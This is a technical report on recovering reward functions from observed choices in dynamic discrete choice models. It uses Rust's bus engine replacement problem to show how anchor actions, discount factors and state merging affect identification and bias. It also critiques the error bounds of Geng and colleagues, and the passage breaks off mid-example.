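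Q(s, A) = g(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, A) [ Q(s′, A) − log π(A | s′) ]

The only unknowns are the anchor action's values. The equation describes an agent that always takes the anchor action, so it involves no optimisation and has a unique solution.

In the toy problem, suppose the analyst knows that the reward for replacement is −2. Replacing always leads to mileage 0, where the log probability of replacing is −1.748, so the anchor's value q satisfies q = −2 + 0.5(q + 1.748), which gives q = −2.252. The log odds of keeping at mileage 1 are 0.312, so the value of keeping there is −2.252 + 0.312 = −1.940. The value of mileage 2 is −2.252 + 0.372 = −1.880. Subtracting half the value of mileage 2 from −1.940 leaves −1, the true reward for keeping at mileage 1.

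In *Deep PQR*, Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) carry out these steps with neural networks, for problems with too many states to list. They applied the method to 11 airlines deciding which of 1,770 routes to enter, using staying out as the anchor and assuming its reward was zero. The five routes with the highest estimated rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. In simulations, the method recovered the reward more accurately than three alternatives, but the anchor's true reward in those simulations was zero, as the method assumed. They warn that the method may not perform well when the anchor assumption is false.

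That can easily happen in the bus problem, because "doing nothing" is a common choice of anchor and would seem to mean keeping the engine. The last two columns of the table show the result of setting the reward for keeping to zero at every mileage. Replacing an engine then appears to cost 1.125 at mileage 0 and to earn a profit of 3.125 at mileage 3. The fit is still perfect, so no test on the choice data could expose the mistake. Setting the reward for replacement to zero does no harm here. The true replacement cost is the same at every mileage, so this only adds 2 to every reward.

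Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus show that the known average reward in each state under some reference policy can serve as an anchor. Two rewards that agree on this average can differ only by a shaping function h that satisfies h(s) = γE[h(s′)] when the agent follows the reference policy. The largest value of |h| would then be at most γ times itself, so h must be zero. An anchor action is the special case in which the reference policy always takes the same action. Rawat and Rust mention the case of a policy known to have zero expected reward. If a bus company had once let a fair coin decide its replacements and recorded the average cost at each mileage, those averages would be enough to recover the separate costs of keeping and replacing.

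### Observing the same reward in two environments

Researchers can use experiments to avoid assuming any reward in advance. Suppose a second manager has the same costs as Zurcher but a discount factor of 0.9. The city's scheme of paying 0.5 for a replacement and charging 1 the next month would leave Zurcher's behaviour unchanged. The second manager would count the charge as 0.9 today and so replace fewer engines. Comparing the two managers therefore rules out rewards that fit only one of them.

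Cao and colleagues give the exact condition. Let the two environments have discount factors γ and γ̃ and transition laws P and P̃. A shaping function w in one environment and w̃ in the other change the reward in the same way if, for every state and action,

w(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ_s′ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

If this holds only when w or w̃ is constant, the two sets of choices identify the reward up to an added constant. The choices can't determine that constant, because adding the same number to every reward never changes behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in the same way, as requiring that no non-trivial pair of shaping functions makes the two rewards identical.

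In the toy problem, any two different discount factors satisfy the condition. The two managers' choices give eight log odds, and there are seven rewards to find once the constant is set aside. The extra equation makes it possible to check whether a single reward function fits both managers. If none does, the assumption that they share one must be wrong.

A different transition law does not always help identify the reward. Suppose a second fleet has the same costs and discount factor but runs on longer routes, so that keeping the engine sometimes adds two units of mileage instead of one. In both fleets, replacement is the only way to reach mileage 0, so the payment for replacements and the charge for new engines cancel, and the analyst can't tell whether the reward includes such a scheme.

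Even when the condition holds, the recovered reward can be very sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. With two managers in the toy problem, the calculation divides by the difference between their discount factors, so discount factors of 0.5 and 0.55 could magnify errors in the estimated log probabilities about twentyfold. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how close the system of equations is to having more than one solution.

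A deadline can substitute for a second environment. If each bus retires after a fixed number of months, the manager's choices at a given mileage will change as retirement approaches, even though the rewards stay the same. A result by Cao and colleagues for problems without random transitions implies that four months would be enough to determine the rewards in the toy problem for buses that start with new engines. The analyst must know the buses' value at retirement and observe many buses to estimate how the choice probabilities change from month to month.

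### Why analysts usually fix the discount factor

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows the discount factor γ. In practice, economists often set it to a plausible number such as 0.95, because choices provide no information about it unless the analyst restricts the reward. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that once the analyst fixes the anchor's reward, exactly one reward function fits the choices perfectly for each discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1. Abbring and Daljord (2018) restate this result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

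For example, suppose the analyst of the toy problem knows that a new engine costs nothing to run and that the replacement cost R is the same at every mileage. The analyst does not know R or the running costs at mileages 1, 2 and 3. Each row below leads to exactly the same behaviour.

| Discount factor | R | Running cost at mileage 1 | At mileage 2 | At mileage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.557 | 1.245 | 2.354 | 3.354 |
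| 0.5 (true) | 2.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 3.000 |
| 0.9 | 2.355 | 0.804 | 1.717 | 2.717 |

An impatient manager whose costs rise steeply at first makes the same choices as a patient one whose costs rise more slowly. Costs rise in a straight line only in the middle row. An analyst who assumed a straight line could therefore recover γ from the choices by setting the first two cost increases equal and solving 1.245 − 0.489γ = 1.109 − 0.219γ. But the answer then depends entirely on that assumption. Abbring and Daljord object that such assumptions about the reward's formula often lack any economic justification. The assumed formula can also be too weak to estimate γ precisely, as with Rust's buses.

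Abbring and Daljord prefer to look for a change that affects the future but not the present reward. One of their examples is a loyalty scheme in which petrol buyers collect points towards a prize. An extra point brings the prize closer without making today's petrol more useful. If customers buy more often as they approach the prize, the increase is evidence of how much they discount it.

Abbring and Daljord show that this intuition, though common in applied work, doesn't always lead to a single discount factor. In an example with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both satisfy the restriction and fit the data. The difference in future value between the states also depends on γ, so an agent who cares little about a large difference can behave like one who cares a lot about a small difference. In general, the number of solutions is finite if the analyst can rule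 out discount factors very close to 1.

For problems like engine replacement, where one action resets the state, the equation is linear in the discount factor γ and has at most one solution, apart from degenerate cases. Applying this to Rust's buses would require two mileages with the same running cost, which Abbring and Daljord admit is questionable. However, the data can contradict this restriction, because there may be no γ between 0 and 1 that satisfies the equation.

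### Identification with a few parameters

Rust's own solution was to assume a formula for the reward with only a few unknown numbers. The toy problem has two parameters, θ₁ and R, and four log odds from which to find them. Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee that the parameters can be found, because some of the equations may repeat the same information.

When the reward is linear in its parameters, the equations are easy to write down. Rawat and Rust show that, with the choice probabilities held at their observed values, each action value is a weighted sum of the parameters plus a known remainder from the shocks. The weights are the discounted amounts of each reward feature that the agent expects to collect, where the features here are the mileage costs and the number of replacements. Subtracting the weights for one action from those for another gives the feature contrast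 in that state. In the toy problem, with γ = 0.5, the log odds of keeping are:

| Mileage | Log odds of keeping | Contrast for θ₁ | Contrast for R | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.557 | −0.250 | 0.861 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.312 | −1.226 | 0.752 | 0.034 |
| 2 | −0.797 | −2.118 | 0.694 | −0.066 |
| 3 | −1.797 | −3.118 | 0.694 | −0.066 |

For example, the equation at mileage 0 is −0.250θ₁ + 0.861R + 0.084 = 1.557. Subtracting the equation for mileage 2 from the one for mileage 3 gives θ₁ = 1, because keeping the engine leads to mileage 3 in both cases and the only difference is one more unit of running cost. Either equation then gives R = 2. Any two of the equations would determine θ₁ and R, since no equation's pair of coefficients on them is a multiple of another's. The other two equations can then be used to check the assumed formula, which is not possible with the unrestricted reward.

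The same condition determines the shape of the likelihood. In an endless record, the average log-likelihood reaches its maximum at the true parameters. If the parameters move away from there in a direction u, the likelihood bends downwards with curvature

Σ_s μ(s) π(keep | s) π(replace | s) [ u · z(s) ]²

where μ(s) is the share of months spent in state s, z(s) is the pair of contrasts there, and u · z(s) is the rate at which the log odds change. Every term is a square, so the curvature is zero only if the log odds stay the same, to first order, in every state the agent visits. A likelihood that bends in every direction therefore rules out other parameter values close to the true ones, which is called local identification. With a linear reward it rules out distant ones as well, because the equations in the table are linear. With a neural network, a distant set of parameters might still fit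 equally well.

The curvature constant C_H is a lower bound on this bending over all directions of unit length. In the toy problem the curvature ranges from 0.036 to 0.471, so C_H can be at most 0.036. The curvature is smallest when R rises by 1 for every 0.47 added to θ₁. These two changes partly offset each other, because a higher replacement cost makes Zurcher keep engines longer and a higher running cost makes him replace them sooner. With 1,000 months of data, the standard errors would be about 0.15 for R and 0.08 for θ₁.

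The smallest curvature falls to zero if the analyst also tries to estimate a fixed monthly cost κ for running a bus, which Zurcher pays only when he keeps the engine. Raising κ and R by the same amount lowers every reward equally, so it does not change behaviour. The contrast for κ is therefore the negative of the contrast for R in all four states. No amount of data can separate the two, even though there are four log odds and only three parameters. Merging states can cause the same failure in a previously identified model by averaging away the differences between contrasts, as a later section explains.

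## Building a smaller decision problem by merging states

After merging states, the analyst can run the nested fixed-point method on the clusters, with the same actions, discount factor and reward parameters θ. But states in the same cluster can have different rewards and transition probabilities, so the analyst has to decide which reward and transition probabilities to assign to each action in the cluster.

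### Averaging rewards and transitions

Geng and colleagues use averages for both. Let w(s) be the weight of state s within its cluster, which they set to the state's share of the cluster's observations. The reward and the transition law for cluster c are then

r̃(c, a; θ) = Σ_{s in c} w(s) r(s, a; θ)

P̃(c′ | c, a) = Σ_{s in c} w(s) Σ_{s′ in c′} P(s′ | s, a)

In the toy bus problem, suppose the analyst merges mileages 0 and 1 into a "low" cluster and mileages 2 and 3 into a "high" one, and the record has equally many months at each mileage, so every weight is one half. Keeping the engine costs nothing at mileage 0 and θ₁ at mileage 1, so the average cost in the low cluster is 0.5θ₁. Keeping the engine at mileage 0 leads to mileage 1, in the low cluster, and keeping it at mileage 1 leads to mileage 2, in the high cluster.

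| Action and cluster | Reward | Chance that the next cluster is low | Chance that it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, low | −0.5θ₁ | 50% | 50% |
| Keep, high | −2.5θ₁ | 0% | 100% |
| Replace, either cluster | −R | 100% | 0% |

The action values Q̃ of the merged problem satisfy a soft Bellman equation of the usual form:

Q̃(c, a) = r̃(c, a; θ) + γ Σ_c′ P̃(c′ | c, a) log Σ_b exp Q̃(c′, b)

Repeated updating still converges to the only solution, because the extra averaging over the states in a cluster cannot widen the gap between two guesses. The likelihood also keeps its form, except that every state in a cluster now has the same choice probabilities:

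L̃(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ Q̃(Π(sᵢ), aᵢ; θ) − log Σ_b exp Q̃(Π(sᵢ), b; θ) ]

### What merging saves

The inner loop now works with a table of n_s clusters by n_a actions, however many states the original problem had. If Rust had used a separate state for every mile instead of 5,000-mile bins, a Newton step with a standard linear solver would have taken 5,000³ (125 billion) times as many operations.

Computing the averages usually adds little computation. When the reward is linear in θ, the analyst can average its features once, before the search begins, as with the 0.5 and 2.5 in the table above. When the reward is nonlinear, the analyst must compute new averages for every θ, which takes one pass over the states or the data each time.

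Merging also gives the analyst more data for each estimate. In 1,000 months of the toy bus problem, the agent keeps an engine at mileage 3 only about 10 times, but keeps one in the high cluster about 70 times. The standard error of the estimated log odds of replacement is about 0.34 at mileage 3 and 0.14 in the high cluster. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that people often merge states for this reason when data are scarce, and that choosing how much to merge is then an important practical problem. However, the high-cluster estimate is an average over two mileages at which the agent behaves differently.

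### The bus costs estimated from two clusters

Suppose the record is endless, so that sampling error does not obscure the effect of merging. The merged likelihood then depends on the choices only through the share of replacements in each cluster. The agent replaces 17.4 per cent of engines at mileage 0 and 42.3 per cent at mileage 1, which gives a share of 29.84 per cent in the low cluster. The share in the high cluster is 77.36 per cent. The log odds of replacement are therefore −0.855 in the low cluster and 1.229 in the high cluster. With two parameters, the merged model can match both log odds exactly, and its likelihood is highest when it does.

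The log odds in the model depend on the value of each cluster, which we calculate from the observed shares. Replacing costs R and leads to the low cluster from either cluster, so it has the same action value in both. The value of a cluster is this action value minus the log probability of replacing, as in the anchor calculation of the previous section. The low cluster is therefore worth log(0.7736 / 0.2984) = 0.953 more than the high one.

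Subtracting the value of keeping from the value of replacing gives one equation for each cluster:

Low: 0.5θ₁ − R + 0.25 × 0.953 = −0.855

High: 2.5θ₁ − R + 0.5 × 0.953 = 1.229

The factors 0.25 and 0.5 are the discount factor times the chance that keeping leads to the high cluster. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 2θ₁ + 0.238 = 2.084, so θ₁ = 0.923. The first equation then gives R = 1.55. The true values are θ₁ = 1 and R = 2.

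Most of the error comes from the value of a new engine. At the true parameters, a bus with a new engine is worth −0.504. In the merged model, replacement leads to the low cluster, which also contains buses at mileage 1 and is worth only −1.065. The merged model therefore undervalues replacement. With θ₁ = 1 and R = 2, it predicts that the agent replaces 23 per cent of low-mileage engines and 75 per cent of high-mileage ones, less often than it really does. The estimator compensates mainly by lowering the replacement cost.

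An error of 0.45 in R is about three times the standard error of 0.15 that the full model would have with 1,000 months of data. Nobody would merge these four states in practice, because the full problem is easy to solve. But the example shows that the error can be large even when the clusters look natural and the merged model exactly matches the replacement share in each cluster.

### The choice of averaging weights

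Equal weights are only one option. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) allows any non-negative weights that add up to one within each cluster. An analyst could even give all the weight to one representative state, as happens when replacing a continuous variable with a grid of points.

The next table shows how this affects the bus estimates. Every row uses the same recorded choices, and only the weights in the merged model differ.

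| Weights | Estimated θ₁ | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|
| All on mileages 0 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Equal | 0.92 | 1.55 |
| All on mileages 1 and 3 | 1.04 | 2.37 |
| True values | 1.00 | 2.00 |

In the first row, a low-mileage engine costs nothing to run and never leaves the low cluster. The shocks are then the agent's only reason to replace it, so the replacement cost must be very low to explain why the agent replaces 30 per cent of such engines. In the third row, keeping a low-mileage engine always costs θ₁ and moves the engine to the high cluster, which makes replacement attractive even at a high replacement cost.

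Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, suggest spreading the weight over many states in each cluster, because a few states may be unrepresentative. They add that the relationship between the weights and the error was not yet well understood. When all the states in a cluster have the same true value, their error bound is zero whatever the weights are.

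Another drawback of taking weights from the data is that they depend on how the agent behaved, so a different policy in the same environment would lead to a different merged problem. A long record of the toy bus would contain more months at mileages 0 and 2 than at 1 and 3, though the estimates barely change, to 0.92 and 1.54. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the agent's policy never takes it to the places where it could earn a reward. Those places get no weight, so the whole task can collapse into a single state with a reward of zero.

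### Averages over states and averages over actions

Another problem, easy to miss in the formulas of Geng and colleagues, is that their merged model and their algorithm average over different observations. They define the model by averaging over all the observations in a cluster, but the algorithm computes the value of an action by averaging only over those in which the agent took that action. Their proof treats the second average as an ordinary sample estimate of the first, but the two generally differ, however much data there is.

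The reason is that the agent knows which state it is in. In the bus example, it keeps 83 per cent of engines at mileage 0 and 58 per cent at mileage 1. The two mileages are equally common in the record, so 59 per cent of the months in which it kept a low-mileage engine were at mileage 0. The algorithm would therefore estimate that keeping a low-mileage engine leads to the high cluster 41 per cent of the time. The merged model defines this probability as 50 per cent, the rate that would occur if the agent kept every engine.

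The average running costs shift in the same way, from 0.5θ₁ to 0.41θ₁ in the low cluster and from 2.5θ₁ to 2.31θ₁ in the high one. Nothing changes for replacement, which has the same cost and the same result at every mileage. The two equations become

Low: 0.411θ₁ − R + 0.206 × 0.953 = −0.855

High: 2.314θ₁ − R + 0.5 × 0.953 = 1.229

and their solution is θ₁ = 0.948 and R = 1.441. The algorithm thus gets closer to the true running cost than the merged model as defined, and further from the true replacement cost. There is no reason to expect the same pattern in other problems.

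The gap disappears if the agent chooses a given action equally often in every state of a cluster. States with equal action values meet this condition, so the gap should be small when the clusters are good and should grow with coarser clusters. An analyst could also remove the gap by weighting each observation by the inverse of the estimated probability of its action in the original state. This requires estimating the choice probabilities before merging, and the weights become erratic when some actions are rare.

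### Lost history

Even with the right averages, the sequence of clusters that a bus passes through usually isn't a Markov process. In the merged model, a low-mileage engine that the agent keeps has a 50 per cent chance of moving to the high cluster, however long it has been in the low one. In reality, a new engine moves there after the agent has kept it exactly twice. The average in the merged model is also two, but one new engine in eight is still in the low cluster after the agent has kept it three times.

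Past decisions therefore help predict future ones. If the agent replaced the engine last month, the bus is at mileage 0 and the chance of another replacement is 17 per cent. If the agent kept the engine and the bus is still in the low cluster, the bus must be at mileage 1, where the chance is 42 per cent. The merged model would assign the same probability in both cases.

Rust found this pattern in the newer buses. Bins that were too wide could have produced it, but probably didn't, since his estimates barely changed when he used finer bins.

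The merged model also describes an agent that knows less than the real one. The real agent can tell mileage 0 from mileage 1 and plans accordingly, while the agent in the merged model plans as though the mileage within the cluster were redrawn each month. Part of the error in R comes from attributing the real agent's choices to this less informed one.

### When merging loses nothing

Some merges cause none of these problems. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts existing proposals for merging states into five types by what the states in a cluster must have in common.

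The strictest condition is that, under each action, every state in a cluster has the same reward and the same probability of moving to each cluster. Computer scientists call this kind of merge a bisimulation. For example, if the bus record includes colour, which affects neither costs nor wear, an analyst can merge red and blue buses at the same mileage without losing anything. The weights used to average over the states in a cluster don't matter, because the numbers being averaged are equal. The sequence of clusters is also Markov, and *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) singles out bisimulation for this property.

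Bisimulation preserves the reward itself. For estimation, the rewards of merged states must be equal at every θ the outer loop might evaluate, not just the true one. The merged likelihood is then the same function of θ as the original, with the same maximum. The four mileages of the toy bus do not meet this condition. Keeping the engine at mileages 2 and 3 leads to the same state, but the running costs differ by θ₁, so the two states would match only if mileage had no effect on costs.

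A weaker condition is that each action has the same value in both states. Suppose that keeping an engine costs 1 in state X and leads to a state worth −1, while in state Y it costs 0.5 and leads to a state worth −2. With γ = 0.5, keeping is worth −1.5 in both. If replacement also has the same value in both, the agent behaves identically in X and Y, although neither the rewards nor the transitions match.

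Merging X and Y with equal weights gives an average cost of 0.75 and an average next value of −1.5, so keeping is again worth −0.75 − 0.75 = −1.5. Any other weights would also give −1.5. The merged model therefore reproduces the true choice probabilities at the true θ, so the true θ still maximises the likelihood in an endless record. But the merged model loses the reward for each state, since keeping costs 0.75 in neither X nor Y. At other values of θ, the action values in X and Y may differ, and then the merged likelihood no longer matches the original. Merging states with equal action values thus preserves behaviour and values but not the reward function. It can also leave other values of θ that fit as well as the true one, as the next section explains.

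Equal choice probabilities are an even weaker condition, and merging states on that basis can be misleading. Suppose a bus can go to either of two depots. The agent makes the same decisions at both, with the same later consequences, but the first charges a rent of 1 on arrival. The agent must pay the rent whatever it does there, so the rent doesn't affect its choices at the depot. It does affect the choice of depot, where the log odds favour the second by 0.5, or 62 to 38. Merging the depots gives both destinations the same value, so the merged model would predict an even split at the true parameters. An analyst could fit the data only by adding a spurious immediate reward of 0.5 for setting off towards the second depot.

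Like the shaping function h in the previous section, the rent lowers every action value at the depot by the same amount. Two states with equal choice probabilities therefore have equal action values only if their values V are also equal.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, found the same problem with agents that always take the best action. In their grid world, a state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Merging states with equal action values removed only the counter. Merging states with the same best action removed everything except the horizontal position, but the best policy for this much smaller problem was not optimal in the original. When they also required the best action to have the same value, the merge kept both positions, and the resulting policy was again optimal in the original problem.

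### Error bounds for states that are nearly alike

In most applications no two states match exactly. Abel and colleagues studied what happens when the states in a cluster differ by at most ε. They measured how much reward an agent loses if it solves the merged problem and follows the solution in the original one, for rewards between 0 and 1 and an agent without shocks. If the action values differ by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². If instead the rewards and transitions differ by at most ε, the bound is

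2ε (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

where |S| is the number of original states. With γ = 0.9 and a million states, these bounds are 200ε and about 1.8 billion ε. No agent can lose more than 10 in this setting, so the first bound says something useful when ε is below 0.05 and the second only when ε is below about 0.000000006. These are worst cases, but they help to explain why methods for merging states often compare action values, even though the analyst has to estimate those first.

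Abel and colleagues also considered merging states with similar softmax probabilities. To obtain a bound, they had to assume that the sum Σ_b exp Q(s, b) is also similar across the states in a cluster. In the model with Gumbel shocks, this sum is exp V(s), so the assumption rules out cases like the two depots.

For estimating rewards, it matters more how far the merged action values Q̃ can be from the true ones. Whitt bounded this error in 1978 for one representative state per cluster. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy extended the bounds to any weights. They showed that if the best table with one number per cluster and action is off by at most ε, Q̃ is off by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

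The proof also works for the soft Bellman equation. Let f be the best approximation, which is within ε of Q. Before averaging, one round of the merged update takes f to values within γε of Q. Averaging Q over a cluster gives a number within ε of f, so the full round moves f by at most (1 + γ)ε. Each later round moves it by at most γ times as much as the one before, so the total movement is at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). Adding the initial error of ε gives the bound 2ε/(1 − γ).

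In the bus example, the largest difference within a cluster is between the values of keeping at mileages 0 and 1, which are −0.695 and −1.940. The best single approximation to both is their midpoint, so ε = 0.62 and the bound is 2.49. The largest error of the merged solution at the true parameters is 0.63, close to the smallest that any two-cluster table could achieve. But the estimated replacement cost was 22 per cent too low, so a nearly optimal table of action values does not guarantee good reward estimates.

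The bound can hold with equality. The example in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's proof includes a state in which the agent incurs a cost c once before moving to a second state, where it incurs no further cost. Suppose an analyst merges these two states and gives all the weight to the first. In the merged problem, the agent stays in the same cluster and incurs c every period, so the total is c/(1 − γ) instead of c. With γ = 0.99, the total is 100c. The merged bus problem has a milder form of this defect, since an engine can stay in the low cluster month after month.

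The factor 1/(1 − γ) makes the bound very loose for patient agents. With Rust's monthly discount factor of 0.9999, the merged action values could be off by up to 20,000 times the error of the best table. The guarantee for policies is weaker still. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) restates an earlier result that following the merged solution can lose up to 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the error of the best fit to the state values, provided every cluster contains a state with positive weight.

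Tsitsiklis and Van Roy call this a severe weakness, although they expect real problems to rarely come close to the worst case. They regard the bounds as a minimum standard for a sound method and show that some alternatives fail to meet it. One of their examples fits a straight line to the state values by least squares after each round of updating, and the estimates can grow without limit even though the line could represent the true values perfectly. Merging states can't cause this, because averaging never magnifies an error. Geng and colleagues use Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's factor of 2/(1 − γ) to bound the error in the reward parameters.

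## How merging states biases estimates and weakens identification

With two clusters and unlimited data from the toy bus problem, the estimates were θ₁ = 0.92 and R = 1.55, while the true values are 1 and 2. More data would not help, because the merged model is wrong and its likelihood peaks in the wrong place. Econometricians call the location of that peak a pseudo-true value. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, point out that it is often unclear how this value relates to the quantity the researcher wanted to know. For merged states, Geng and colleagues proved a limit on the distance between the pseudo-true and true values. The limit depends on how sharply the merged likelihood curves, and merging can make that likelihood completely flat in some directions.

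### The asymptotic error and the Q error

Write θ* for the true parameters and θ̃ for the value that the merged estimate approaches as the record grows. The asymptotic error is the squared distance between them:

ε_asy = ‖θ̃ − θ*‖²

In the bus example it is (0.923 − 1)² + (1.555 − 2)² = 0.204. An analyst with real data can't calculate it, because θ* is unknown.

The Q error is easier to estimate. It treats one state in each cluster as the cluster's representative. With Π(s) as the representative of state s, the Q error is

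ε_Q = max over s and a of | Q(s, a; θ*) − Q(Π(s), a; θ*) |

Let mileage 0 represent the low cluster and mileage 2 the high one. Keeping the engine is worth −0.695 at mileage 0 and −1.940 at mileage 1, a difference of 1.245. The corresponding difference in the high cluster is 1.000, and replacement has the same value at every mileage. The Q error is the largest of these differences, 1.245. It depends only on the true action values, which the analyst can estimate before estimating θ, as the next section explains.

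### From action values to reward parameters

Theorem 1 of Geng and colleagues connects the two errors:

ε_asy ≤ 4 ε_Q / (C_H (1 − γ))

The proof uses average log-likelihoods over an infinitely long record. Let L(θ*) be the average for the true model at the true parameters, and L̃(θ) the average for the merged model at any θ.

Suppose the merged action values at θ* are off by at most δ. The log probability of a choice is its action value minus the log-sum-exp of all the action values in that state. Each of these two terms is off by at most δ, so

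L(θ*) − L̃(θ*) ≤ 2δ

The previous section showed that δ is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the error of the best table with one number per cluster and action. One such table gives every state the action values of its cluster's representative. Its error is exactly the Q error, ε_Q, so the best table's error is at most ε_Q. Hence δ ≤ 2ε_Q/(1 − γ), and the likelihood gap is at most 4ε_Q/(1 − γ).

The next inequality concerns the merged likelihood alone. It is highest at θ̃, and the proof needs to limit how much lower it is at θ*. In an endless record, no set of choice probabilities has a higher average log-likelihood than the true set, so L̃(θ̃) ≤ L(θ*). Subtracting L̃(θ*) from both sides gives

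L̃(θ̃) − L̃(θ*) ≤ L(θ*) − L̃(θ*) ≤ 4ε_Q/(1 − γ)

So the merged likelihood is nearly as high at θ* as at its peak, θ̃. If the likelihood were almost flat, θ* could still be far from θ̃. Geng and colleagues therefore assume strong concavity, which means that moving away from θ̃ lowers the merged likelihood by at least C_H times the squared distance. Dividing by C_H gives the theorem.

The constant 4 should be 8 if C_H is the smallest curvature of the likelihood, as it was earlier in this report. A curve with curvature C falls by C/2 times the squared distance from its peak, but Geng and colleagues leave out the one-half in their published proof. The bus example confirms that the one-half is needed. The merged likelihood is 0.0070 lower at θ* than at θ̃, and the quadratic formula predicts a drop of 0.0074 with the one-half and 0.0149 without it.

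### How loose the bound is

The table compares each quantity in the proof with its bound, for a bus record with equally many months at each mileage.

| Quantity | Actual value | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error in the merged action values (δ) | 0.63 | 4.98 |
| Likelihood gap at θ* | 0.036 | 9.96 |
| Fall in the merged likelihood from θ̃ to θ* | 0.007 | 9.96 |
| Squared parameter error | 0.204 | 9.96/C_H |

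The smallest curvature of the merged likelihood at its peak is 0.046, so C_H is at most 0.046. This makes the last bound at least 220, or 440 with the corrected constant. The corrected bound guarantees only that the estimates lie within 21 units of the truth, while the actual distance is 0.45.

With Rust's discount factor of 0.9999 and C_H = 0.05, guaranteeing a squared error below 0.01 would require a Q error of about 0.00000001, even with the published constant.

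The bound is loose partly because it measures differences from a representative state. Measuring from the midpoint of each cluster's values, as in the previous section, halves the bound on δ to 2.49. Li and Bertsekas (2025), in *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, prove a similar bound that also covers soft aggregation, where a state can belong partly to several clusters, but they describe their bound as conservative and possibly quite poor.

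A bigger improvement is possible when the Q error is small. The theorem limits the squared distance, so a hundredfold reduction in the Q error reduces the guaranteed distance only tenfold. But the limit of 2δ on the likelihood gap assumes the worst for every recorded choice. Averaged over the agent's actual choice probabilities, most of the error cancels, and a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma limits the gap to δ²/2. With C_H as the smallest curvature, the rest of the proof then gives

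‖θ̃ − θ*‖ ≤ δ/√C_H ≤ 2ε_Q / ((1 − γ)√C_H)

Now the guaranteed distance shrinks in proportion to the Q error. This version is tighter than the corrected theorem whenever ε_Q is below 2(1 − γ), which equals 1 in the toy problem.

The square also matters in the finite-sample bound, which the next section covers. There, Geng and colleagues use Theorem 1 as if it bounded the distance rather than its square. This does not follow when the right-hand side is below 1, because the theorem bounds the distance by the square root of the right-hand side, which is then larger than the right-hand side itself.

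### Clusters with similar Q errors and very different estimates

Since the bound is so loose, clusterings with similar Q errors can give very different estimates. The next table shows the results of splitting the two bus clusters one at a time.

| Clusters | Q error | Estimated θ₁ | Estimated R | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 1.245 | 0.92 | 1.55 | 0.204 |
| {0, 1}, {2} and {3} | 1.245 | 0.92 | 1.54 | 0.22 |
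| {0}, {1} and {2, 3} | 1.000 | 1.00 | 2.04 | 0.002 |

Splitting the high cluster brings no improvement, whereas splitting the low one removes 99 per cent of the squared error but only a fifth of the Q error.

Merging mileages 0 and 1 undervalues a new engine, as the previous section showed, and this affects the replacement decision at every mileage. Merging mileages 2 and 3 does much less harm because keeping the engine leads to mileage 3 from either one. The Q error measures how much action values differ within a cluster, but not how many other decisions depend on that cluster.

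Leaving a variable out of the model is an extreme kind of merging, since it puts all states that differ only in that variable into the same cluster. Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan (2022), in *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Modeling*, warn that this can bias the estimates even if the researcher isn't interested in the variable.

### One cluster for every state

So far the merged likelihood has had a single peak. Theorem 1 assumes this for every clustering the analyst might consider, but the toy bus problem violates the assumption if all four mileages go into one cluster.

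With equal weights, keeping the engine then costs 1.5θ₁ on average, and replacing it costs R. Both actions lead back to the same cluster, so the future is worth the same either way and cancels. The log odds of replacement are

1.5θ₁ − R

The agent replaces the engine in 53.6 per cent of all months, so the log odds of replacement are 0.144. The data determine only the combination 1.5θ₁ − R, and every pair of costs for which it equals 0.144 fits equally well, including θ₁ = 1 with R = 1.36 and θ₁ = 2 with R = 2.86.

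Even the estimate of the combination has the wrong sign. The true value is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so a replacement costs more than an average month of running the old engine. The real agent replaces engines partly to save money later. The merged model has no later savings, so it can fit the replacements only if they are cheap compared with running costs.

The curvature is 0.81 in the steepest direction and exactly zero in the direction where R rises by 1.5 for every unit of θ₁. The zero curvature makes the bound infinite, even though the Q error is only 2.11 when mileage 1 represents all four mileages.

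### Equal values for different reasons

Identification can also fail when the Q error is zero. For example, a driver accepts or declines each trip and ignores the future, so γ = 0. Accepting is worth θ₁ for a night trip and θ₂ for an airport trip, and declining is worth 0. The reward features of accepting are (1, 0) for night trips and (0, 1) for airport trips. The true values of both parameters are 1, so the driver accepts 73 per cent of trips of each kind.

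With the two kinds kept apart, each acceptance rate reveals one parameter. The action values are the same for both, so an analyst who groups states by action value would merge them, with a Q error of zero. If the two kinds are equally common, accepting is worth 0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ in the merged model. The log odds of accepting are 1, which gives

θ₁ + θ₂ = 2

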